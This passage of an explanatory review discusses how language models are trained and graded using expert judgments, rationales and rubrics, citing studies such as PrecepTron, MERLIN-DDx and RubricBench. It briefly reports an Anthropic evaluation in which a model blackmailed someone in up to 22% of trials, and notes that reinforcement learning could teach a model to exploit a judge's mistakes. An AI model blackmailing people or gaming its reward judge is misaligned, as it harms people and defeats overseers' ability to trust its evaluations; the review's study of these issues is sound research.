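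The researchers compared PrecepTron with the same model before training and with three leading models from 2026 or earlier, which received only the published rubric. A grader's score counted as agreeing with the physicians' score if it was within one point on the two tasks scored from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum score on the others.

| Agreement with physicians on | Before training | PrecepTron | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Between physicians |
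|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in difficult published cases | 82% | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 46% | 61% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 67% |
| Treatment and management decisions | 72% | 80% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 87% | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Training improved agreement on all five tasks, and PrecepTron matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three. An average of the three leading models' scores reached 83% and 44% on the first two tasks, worse than PrecepTron, and did about as well as PrecepTron on the others. Averaging can cancel the models' individual quirks, but it can't adjust their scores to how strict this particular panel was.

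The researchers also report a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Kappa with physicians on | Before training | PrecepTron | Three leading models | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in difficult published cases | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.92 |
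| Treatment and management decisions | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Consultation notes | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |

By this measure, all three leading models did better than PrecepTron on management decisions and emergency diagnoses, although they were given no physicians' scores. On the emergency cases, training raised agreement but lowered kappa.

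The two measures can diverge because agreement within one point is easy to achieve. A grader that gave every answer a 4 would agree with the physicians whenever they gave a 3, 4 or 5, but its kappa would be zero. The researchers found no collapse toward the most common score in PrecepTron, having repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training data to prevent it. Without this step, kappa on the consultation notes averaged 0.51 over repeated training runs, down from 0.72, while agreement within one point hardly changed. A developer who collects scores only for good answers may therefore get a model that has learned little about recognizing bad ones.

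Prompting worked less well than training. When the researchers put five of the scored examples into Qwen3-32B's prompt, its agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. They also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the wording that best reproduces the physicians' scores. With the resulting prompt, agreement on management decisions fell from 72% to 63%. Some other results improved, but neither method helped consistently.

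The physicians' standard may be easier to learn from examples than to state in instructions, as Polanyi might have expected. But the first prompt contained only five examples, while training for the diagnostic reasoning task used 93. The researchers also tried these prompts only on Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might have learned more from them.

### What PrecepTron learned

The trained model may have partly learned how generous the physicians were. On the diagnostic reasoning task, the physicians gave an average of 74% of the available points, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%. Agreement requires a score within 10 points, so a grader that ranked every answer exactly as the physicians did but scored it 15 percentage points lower would never agree with them. Training could correct that difference without teaching the model anything new about medicine. To measure what else training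 taught, researchers could shift each grader's scores so that its average matched the physicians', then compare the graders again.

Generosity is still part of a professional standard, but a developer could learn a panel's average from a few dozen scores and a subtraction.

The comparison with physicians also favors the model, because the researchers compared PrecepTron with the physicians' agreed or average score when one was available, but compared individual physicians with each other. Suppose each physician's score is the ideal score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two physicians' scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. For a grader that always gave the ideal score, the difference from the two physicians' average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. A model can therefore agree with the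 physicians' combined score as closely as physicians agree with each other and still be a worse grader than a typical physician.

The researchers kept all answers to a given case in either the training set or the test set, so PrecepTron was tested on new cases. Some tasks had very few cases. The 93 training examples for diagnostic reasoning were answers to two cases, and the test used answers to four others. For management decisions, the researchers trained on two cases and tested on three. The physicians' scores for both training and testing came from the same studies, so the results don't show that a different panel would accept PrecepTron's grades.

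The researchers did test for one shortcut, giving extra credit for AI style. They retrained the diagnostic reasoning grader without any AI-written answers and found no sign that it had taken this shortcut. They advise anyone who builds such a grader to check whether it favors longer answers, but report no such check on PrecepTron.

PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. This makes it useful for research, but those findings are mostly about averages, which can hide errors on single answers. In one case, GPT-5 was given only that a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart, fatigue and the start of another symptom. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. The patient actually had an abnormal opening between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron scored the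 answer 5 out of 5, even though that score should mean the correct diagnosis was on the list. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that it may reflect the leniency of the panel of physicians whose scores PrecepTron learned to reproduce.

PrecepTron learned to grade answers rather than treat patients. A grader sees a finished answer and often the correct diagnosis, while a doctor has to decide which questions to ask and when to change course. The researchers found that GPT-5 could earn at least 80% of the points on all four diagnostic reasoning test cases after reading at most about the first 40 words of each. They suspect that existing rubrics reward good guesses and don't test whether a model can revise its first impression. A developer could use a grader like PrecepTron as a reward model, but the model it trained might also learn to make good guesses.

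### When experts want different things

Experts may disagree because their priorities differ, but the case for pooling their choices assumes that most disagreements are errors. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict which research proposals individual scientists would prefer. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system learned from 15 of each person's choices and was tested on the other 10.

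A language model first scored every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. The system then used the same preference formula as a reward model, with the gap between two proposals given by

gap = sum of (weight × difference in criterion score) + adjustments from conditional rules

The system began with general weights and rules learned from language models' verdicts, which drew partly on later citations. It then adjusted the weights for each researcher and added personal rules that corrected errors on that researcher's earlier choices without creating new errors.

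On the test pairs, the full system scored 0.693 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about, and a prediction counts only if it stays the same when the two proposals are swapped. A language model given the 15 comparisons directly in its prompt scored 0.479. Part of that gap may come from consistency, as it did with Goldberg's formulas. The system's formula uses the difference between the two proposals' scores, so its prediction is the same in either order, while a language model's may not be.

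The individual choices contributed very little. The general weights and rules scored 0.680 without any of a researcher's choices. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. With only 70 test comparisons, the improvement of 0.013 is roughly one additional correct prediction, so the study is weak evidence that a system can learn someone's taste from 15 choices.

The study is better evidence that tastes differ. Two of the researchers judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. A single standard can match only one of them on each of those five pairs, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices, or 75%. The full system could make a different prediction for each researcher, and it got both right on three of the five. It raised correct predictions from four to eight out of ten for one researcher but lowered them from seven to six for the other.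 These two researchers were selected as an illustration, so others may disagree less.

Lawyers may differ in the same way. Suppose that 12 of 20 lawyers prefer a Dewberry summary that lists the questions the Court left open, and the other eight prefer a shorter one that gives only the holding. The preference formula turns this 60–40 split into a small score gap of about 0.4. In reinforcement learning, the main model earns more reward whenever it lists the questions, so it may learn to do so almost every time. This corrects an error if the eight lawyers overlooked the questions, but it discards a legitimate standard if they write for busy clients who want only the result.

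The choices look identical in both situations, but a developer can get some evidence by showing each lawyer a few of the same pairs several weeks later. If lawyers reverse their own choices about as often as they contradict their colleagues, most of the disagreement is probably inconsistency, and pooling will help. If they make the same choices again, they may be applying different standards or repeating the same oversight, and the developer will have to ask them why.

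## What experts' written reasons add

Lawyers' written reasons for preferring a summary can show whether they valued its care or its length, which their choices alone leave unclear. A reason such as "it lists the questions the Court left open" provides training evidence that the lawyer valued care.

The lawyer's reason may be incomplete, as Polanyi would expect, or sincere but wrong. Writing a reason also takes longer than making a choice. Researchers therefore often have a language model write the reasons, as in most of the studies below. Such studies can show whether reasons improve training, but not whether an expert's reasons are better than a model's.

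### Before the answer, after it, or apart from it

The most common method puts the reason before the answer. The model then learns two things in sequence:

probability of reason and answer = probability of the reason, given the case × probability of the answer, given the case and the reason

A model trained to write a reason before its answer bases the answer on that reason. This lets it work through a hard problem before answering, but a mistake in the reason can carry over into the answer. If the reason comes after the answer in training, the answer can't draw on it, so the reason can help only indirectly, by changing which details of the case affect the model's answer.

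*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on five kinds of Chinese-language task, such as identifying a writer's stance. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model generated the reasons after being given the correct answers. The table gives average scores for trained models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

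| Training material | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason, then answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Answer, then reason | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Answers and reasons as separate examples | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples with equal weight | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on answers alone at every size. Training normally averages the model's error over every token, so if a one-token answer is followed by a 99-token reason, the answer gets 1% of the weight. The model can reduce this average by learning to write plausible reasons while hardly improving its answers. Shi and colleagues instead averaged the errors on answers and reasons separately, then added the two averages, so each counted for half.

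The models that wrote a reason first did worst, mostly because they misread the text. Their logic was usually sound, but they tended to analyze the whole text when one key passage would have been enough, and each extra passage was another chance to misread.

Reasons also helped with kinds of task that were missing from the training data, but mainly in small models. On unfamiliar reading comprehension tasks, adding equally weighted reasons raised the smallest model's score from 28.2 to 39.4, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 80.8 to 81.4. Stronger models may gain less because they have already learned most of what such reasons contain.

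A cheaper kind of reason is a highlighted passage. A lawyer could mark the sentences in Dewberry that decided the case without writing a word. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used passages that people had marked to guide a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word. Their training formula penalized the model for giving wrong answers and for attending to the wrong words:

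total error = error on the answer + mismatch between the model's attention and the marked words

They tried this on four models and 14 versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech. Each model improved on only six to eight of the 14. The most promising result came from teaching a model called BERT to recognize arguments. Highlights improved its score by 14% on topics it had not seen in training, but by only 1% on familiar ones. This would make sense if the highlights led BERT to rely less on each topic's vocabulary and more on the signs of an argument. However, two of the other three models gained nothing on this task, and the third gained only on familiar topics, and not consistently. All four models were small, with fewer than 200 million parameters, and none of the tasks called for a professional's judgment.

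### Hard problems and rare cases

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on reasons tended to help most on tasks where a model trained on answers alone did badly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 datasets, with and without a reason before each answer. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Adding reasons raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of mathematics problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets.

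Much of the gain in mathematics may come from letting the model write down intermediate results. A model that must answer immediately can't do this, however well it has learned the method. Deciding whether a summary should mention an open question involves less calculation, so the gain there could be much smaller.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether reasons teach a model when to be unsure, which is part of expert judgment. They had the model answer each question ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as its confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and computed

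calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's average confidence and its accuracy)

A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 0.5. On the five datasets where reasons helped calibration most, the average error was 0.12 before training. Training on answers alone raised it to 0.51, while training with reasons lowered it to 0.06.

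Adding reasons led to better calibration than answers alone on 12 of the 18 datasets. But changes in calibration closely tracked changes in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Where reasons lowered accuracy most, they also made the model's confidence less reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that reasons will improve a model's calibration on tasks where they don't improve its answers.

Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*, tested training on written reasons in a task closer to professional work. A model had to predict the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge, typically about 12 per patient, from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. Three language models wrote the reasons for 10,400 real admissions, listing the symptoms, ranking possible diagnoses, revising the ranking after laboratory results and then choosing the codes. The researchers fine-tuned two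 copies of each of four Qwen3 models on the same patients and correct codes, but included the reasons in the training data for only one copy.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of correct codes the model found with the share of its predictions that were correct. Macro-F1 gives every code equal weight, whether the disease is rare or common. Micro-F1 pools all the predictions, so it mostly reflects common codes.

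| Model size (parameters) | Macro-F1, codes only | Macro-F1, with reasons | Micro-F1, codes only | Micro-F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 11.3 | 13.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 14 billion | 14.5 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 16.6 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

Reasons improved macro-F1 at every model size but lowered micro-F1 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the three larger models, they added 1.6 to 3.1 points on codes that appeared at least 100 times in training, and 3.9 to 6.4 points on those that appeared 10 to 99 times. A model can learn which findings point to a disease from the codes alone when it has hundreds of examples, but reasons that identify the important finding may help when it has only a few dozen. If the same is true in law, reasons would be most worth buying for unusual disputes, where a developer can't collect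 many verdicts.

Reasons did not make up for having almost no examples. On codes that appeared fewer than ten times, the best model's F1 was only 9.6. After training with reasons, the largest model also ranked the confirmed diagnosis first less often than before any training (36.0% of cases, down from 50.5%), although it included the diagnosis among its top three more often (76.8%, up from 70.3%).

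### Better predictions without better reasons

The reasons in *MERLIN-DDx* may have helped without being especially good. At each step, a model wrote 30 candidates, and a program kept the one whose conclusion best matched the patient's recorded diagnoses or an online medical encyclopedia. If none matched well enough, the model tried again, for up to four rounds. If there was still no good enough match, the training example contained only the answer.

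This filter raised the 8-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 from 13.1 to 16.0 in a preliminary test. But clinicians rated reasons for 42 admissions without knowing which had gone through the process, and they found the processed ones no better than the same model's first attempts. In both groups, about 92% of the reasons for diagnoses were clinically valid, and 67% of the reasons for codes supported the specific code.

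Luck may explain why the filter did not select better reasons. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right conclusion 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 30 faulty attempts does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A developer who keeps only the reasons that lead to the expert's verdict could therefore keep many that the expert would reject.

In the training text, 34% to 40% of the reasons for individual codes were placeholders, because the researchers had corrected the models' code lists to match the hospital's records. The smaller models may have learned mostly from the earlier steps, such as listing symptoms. They may also have picked up medical knowledge from the larger models that wrote the reasons. Frick and colleagues say that future work should find out which features of the training material matter. One test would be to pair each patient's record with the reasons written for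 another patient with the same diagnosis. If the model learned just as much, the link between the reason and the particular case would not be what helps.

### Reasons from scientists' own papers

Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, came closer to testing experts' reasons. They collected 32,557 technical problems from scientific papers, along with the scientists' solution to each and their stated reason for it. For example, one method searches for documents using several of a model's attention heads, because different heads capture different aspects of a text. GPT-4o extracted and condensed the reasons, and Claude Opus 4.8 later rewrote them, so the dataset gives the scientists' reasons in the models' wording.

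Finding the reasons was difficult. Two trained readers agreed less on which words stated a reason than on which stated the problem or the solution. In an early check, only 15.5% of the extracted reasons were distinct from the solution, so the researchers had Claude separate the two. In a later audit, a language model judged 74% of the reasons to be the authors' own justification. Cohen and Hope note that authors often leave their reasoning implicit. Developers who try to collect reasons from existing professional documents may also find that many are unstated.

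The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to answer a problem with a solution and another to give a reason first, then the solution. GPT-5 then scored both copies and the original model from 1 to 10 on 156 problems from papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Average score for | Before training | Solutions only | Reasons and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
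| Feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |

GPT-5 rated the copy trained with reasons higher on 63% of problems and the other copy higher on 21%. But neither copy outscored the original model, so the reasons only limited the damage from training. With a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, reasons made no significant difference.

Length might explain some of the damage. The solutions averaged 38 words and the reasons 58, so the copy trained on solutions alone learned to produce very short answers. GPT-5 may have scored these lower for lacking detail. A control copy trained on longer solutions without reasons would show how much of the difference came from the reasons.

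### What experts do and what they say they do

An expert's choices may be a better source of reasons than the expert's own account. Cho and colleagues tested this with short online math tutoring conversations with children in first to fifth grade. In one, a novice tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3. The child answered 10, and the tutor praised the attempt and awarded a point. An expert who later read the exchange suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

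Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step procedure. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, with a list of options at each step. Cho and colleagues compared this procedure with guidance that GPT-4o generated from 320 conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply. They also had GPT-4o generate guidance without any conversations.

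GPT-4o then used each set of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies, most of them after reading one set of guidance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. It rated its own replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the novices' replies for usefulness and caring only.

| Guidance | Improvement in GPT-4o's replies | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
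|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

When GPT-4o used the guidance inferred from conversations, it outperformed the experts' own guidance by 0.246 points, and it narrowed the novices' gap by a further 0.517. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the experts', so it is worth checking what a model can write unaided before paying experts to describe their methods.

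The guidance from conversations improved on the experts' guidance mainly in tone. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.45 points higher for caring but not significantly higher for usefulness, and novices' replies showed the same pattern. The guidance from conversations told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Great job". The interview procedure listed encouragement as one of many options. It was also a model of how tutors make decisions, so it may have been harder for a beginner to follow than a list of instructions.

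A comparison with general teaching advice gives better evidence that GPT-4o learned something about mathematics tutoring. Replies written with tips from two college teaching centers scored about the same overall as replies written with the guidance from conversations. But the replies written with the guidance from conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness, while those written with the general tips scored as high or higher for caring.

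Cho and colleagues also found that one to three conversations were not enough and that the benefit leveled off as they added more. They take this as evidence that GPT-4o was learning how experts decide and not just copying their style. This evidence is weak, because a model might also need many examples to pick up a style.

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, applied it and scored the results, so it may have favored its own way of writing. It rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above those it wrote without guidance. Eight experienced tutors scored some of the same replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning. No student used the replies, so the study did not measure whether children learned more.

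When Cho and colleagues repeated the model experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guidance from conversations again beat the experts' own guidance, but it no longer did significantly better than guidance written without conversations. With a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' guidance worked best. Experts' explanations may therefore help weak models most. Strong models may need neither the explanations nor the examples for a task as familiar as tutoring children, though law firms' unwritten standards may be less familiar to them.

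The study used the guidance only in prompts and in instructions to novices, and trained no model on it, so it does not show whether inferred reasons would also make better training data. It does suggest a less laborious alternative to written rationales, in which experts only make choices and a model proposes the reasons. The experts could then correct those reasons, which may be easier than writing them.

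### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

Experts who check a model's reasons may approve some that support the wrong verdict. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two recordings of translated speech was better and explain why. Japanese listeners gave verdicts but no explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given hints based on about 300 of the listeners' comparisons, wrote verdicts and reasons for more than 10,000 others.

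The researchers then trained one judge to imitate a model that had already learned the task, and another to imitate a larger model that had not. The second judge was slightly better at picking the overall winner (73.8% accuracy vs. 71.7%) but worse at judging individual qualities such as emotion and timing (a score of 44.6 vs. 52.2). Its explanations were about 50% longer, and listeners preferred them more often, frequently because they seemed better supported by evidence.

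That preference appeared mainly when the judge was wrong about at least one quality or when both judges had picked the wrong winner. Huo and colleagues suspect that length and detail made the mistakes more convincing. A model's explanation of why affiliates' profits do not count could similarly mislead a lawyer reviewing it. Deciding the case before reading the explanation would partly protect the lawyer.

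The study also offers some evidence, from a small sample, that experts' verdicts alone can improve a model's explanations. The researchers gave one judge further training that rewarded only correct verdicts. Listeners then compared its new explanations with its earlier ones in cases where the verdict was the same. They found the new explanations better supported by the audio in 11 of 28 judgments and the old ones in only one, with no meaningful difference in the other 16.

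### Explaining good behavior

AI companies face a similar choice between examples and reasons when they train a model to behave well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to rely on a list of short principles. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model's choices then served as feedback for further training. Much like a rubric, such a principle states a standard without explaining it.

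In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have and explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Both lead authors trained as philosophers, so the document is partly a set of experts' written reasons, though its contributors also include several Claude models. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company is betting that a model trained to reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails.

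Anthropic published a test of this idea in May 2026. In one evaluation, a model could blackmail someone. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that it did so in 22% of trials before the training, 15% after training on examples of good responses, and 3% after training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added. The deliberation made the responses longer, so the two sets of training text differed in length as well as content.

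Anthropic found that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others reduced bad behavior more than demonstrations alone. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas also worked better than demonstrations alone, even though these conversations looked nothing like the tests. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. However, some interventions reduced bad behavior in Anthropic's main tests but not in separate automated audits, so a low rate on one test can be misleading and make the remaining problems harder to detect.

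These results favor reasons over demonstrations, but fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about the constitution also improved Claude's behavior. These texts may have helped by giving the model a fuller picture of the character it was supposed to have, even when they didn't argue for each decision. A developer training a legal model could similarly ask lawyers to describe how a careful adviser would handle a difficult client, as well as to explain why they preferred one summary to another.

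## Whether rubrics, outcomes or other models can replace the expert

Experts need time to make choices and write reasons, and reinforcement learning requires many verdicts. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions, one pass through its training data requires 16,000 verdicts. Developers therefore look for substitutes. An expert can write a rubric once for a model to apply many times, a model can both write and apply the rubric, or the developer can train on a record of what happened afterwards.

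### From a checklist to a reward

In the simplest method, an LLM judge checks one criterion at a time, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets 28 of 30 earns 28 / 30 = 0.93, and one that meets 15 earns 0.50. Mehta and colleagues give a more general formula, in which some criteria can only raise the reward and others can only lower it:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria broken

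The developer chooses α and β. Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required in ComplexConstraints, their collection of prompts with expert-written rubrics, so only the first term remains.

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and they meet 28, 24, 21 and 15 of the 30 criteria. Their rewards average 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Under the group comparison that DeepSeek used, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.5, so the model learns to write more answers like the best one and fewer like the worst. If only a perfect answer earned a reward, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate how often every attempt fails. When each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, all eight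 fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With a 1% chance, they all fail 92% of the time.

With partial credit, a summary of Dewberry could meet 28 of 30 criteria and still get the holding wrong. Weighting the criteria by importance helps, but not much. Suppose a rubric has ten essential, ten important and ten optional criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used (1.0, 0.7 and 0.3). An answer that misses two optional criteria scores 0.97, and one that misses two essential criteria still scores 0.90.

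The weights also made little difference in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from a set of model-written rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Dawes similarly found that knowing which variables to include in his formulas mattered more than knowing how much weight to give them.

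A criterion can also fail because the judge misreads it. One of Mehta and colleagues' rubrics required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The writers therefore grade a sample answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same grade. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. Without such tests, reinforcement learning could teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

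### Training on experts' criteria

Experts wrote 1,000 prompts with rubrics for Mehta and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of them and tested it on the rest and on two benchmarks from other groups.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |
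| MultiChallenge, tasks on remembering instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

The small model gained 15.5 points on the held-out prompts and 8.4 and 10.1 points on the two outside benchmarks. On the held-out prompts, it nearly matched an untrained model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9% of the criteria. The researchers trained the small model only once, so the exact figures could change if they repeated the run.

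Mehta and colleagues did not train a matched copy of their model on model-written rubrics, so their results show that rubric rewards work, but not that experts have to write the rubrics. They point out that another group gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF using model-written rubrics, but call this comparison suggestive because the two groups started from different models and trained them differently.

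The largest gain was in remembering instructions over a long conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. The researchers suspect the model learned to keep track of many requirements at once.

### Applying criteria and writing them

Models can already apply experts' criteria about as well as experts do. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions with rubrics. On 101 of these questions, two experts checked answers against the criteria and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. Three LLM judges agreed with the experts at kappas of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.54.

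Lay people may match expert verdicts less closely than models do. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on 367 criteria from another professional benchmark. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.28 for people without the relevant expertise.

Writing the criteria seems to be much harder for models. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a human verdict on which answer was better. The researchers kept pairs with complicated instructions, pairs with faulty reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the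 annotators' rubric.

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven models tested, human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points, and by about 27 in most cases. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58% with its own rubrics.

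In one example of what the models missed, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that had assumed 3%.

On 100 of the comparisons, the researchers also varied who applied the rubric.

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
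|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human rubric with one from Gemini lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while replacing the people who applied the rubric lowered accuracy by only 7 to 9 points.

### Whether the human rubrics had an advantage

These figures measure agreement with human verdicts, so human rubrics might do well partly because similar people produced both. But the verdicts came with the older datasets, while the rubrics were written by nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields. The annotators hadn't seen the answers, so they could not tailor their criteria to the winning one.

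The rubric writers could still share the earlier judges' outlook. In the savings example, the judges and the rubric writer both thought a good answer should ask for the rate, but a user who wanted a rough figure might prefer a calculation that assumes 3% and says so. When rubric writers and judges share a view, their agreement raises the human rubrics' score even if the view is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also treat their annotators' short rubrics as complete. They found that 54% to 76% of the criteria from five automatic methods matched nothing in the human rubrics, and they call these hallucinations. But some may have been sensible requirements that the annotators left out.

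The choice of comparisons probably widened the gap too. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than chance, which shows that many of the pairs would mislead a judge that relies on appearances. Annotators who knew the benchmark's purpose might have written criteria with this in mind. On more ordinary requests, the models' own rubrics might do better.

Closing part of the gap may not require an expert. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones, often because its criteria rewarded answers for supplying the harmful details a user had requested. Safety questions made up 7% of the benchmark, so this difference accounts for nearly 5 of the gap's 27 points. A developer might close much of that difference by telling the model which requests to refuse.

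The study doesn't show how much of the rest comes from a shared outlook. It would help to have people judge the pairs with no rubric. If they scored close to 92%, the human rubrics would mostly be recording what people see anyway, and the 61% would mean that Gemini's rubrics had misled people. It would also help to collect new verdicts from people with a different background, such as the professionals who would use the answers.

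### Training on human and model rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues ran the matched training comparison that Mehta and colleagues lacked. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, changing only how the judge set the reward. They scored each copy on 1,000 other conversations against the physicians' rubrics.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
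| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did at least as well as the human ones when the model had seen a reference answer, even though the test used rubrics from the same project, which should have favored the human ones. Without a reference answer, rubrics by o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, fell 2.8 points behind the human rubrics, while GPT-4o's gave a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the human ones.

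The gap may be smaller in training (about 3 points) than in judging (27 points) because the two studies used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard comparisons. Training may also be less sensitive to flawed criteria. An irrelevant criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all 16 fail, changes every reward equally, so it doesn't affect which answers the model learns from. A criterion that favors the wrong answer, such as one that rewards a guessed interest rate, would still do harm.

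The best result also depended on expertise, because it used reference answers. A doctor without time to write a rubric might still contribute by answering the question.

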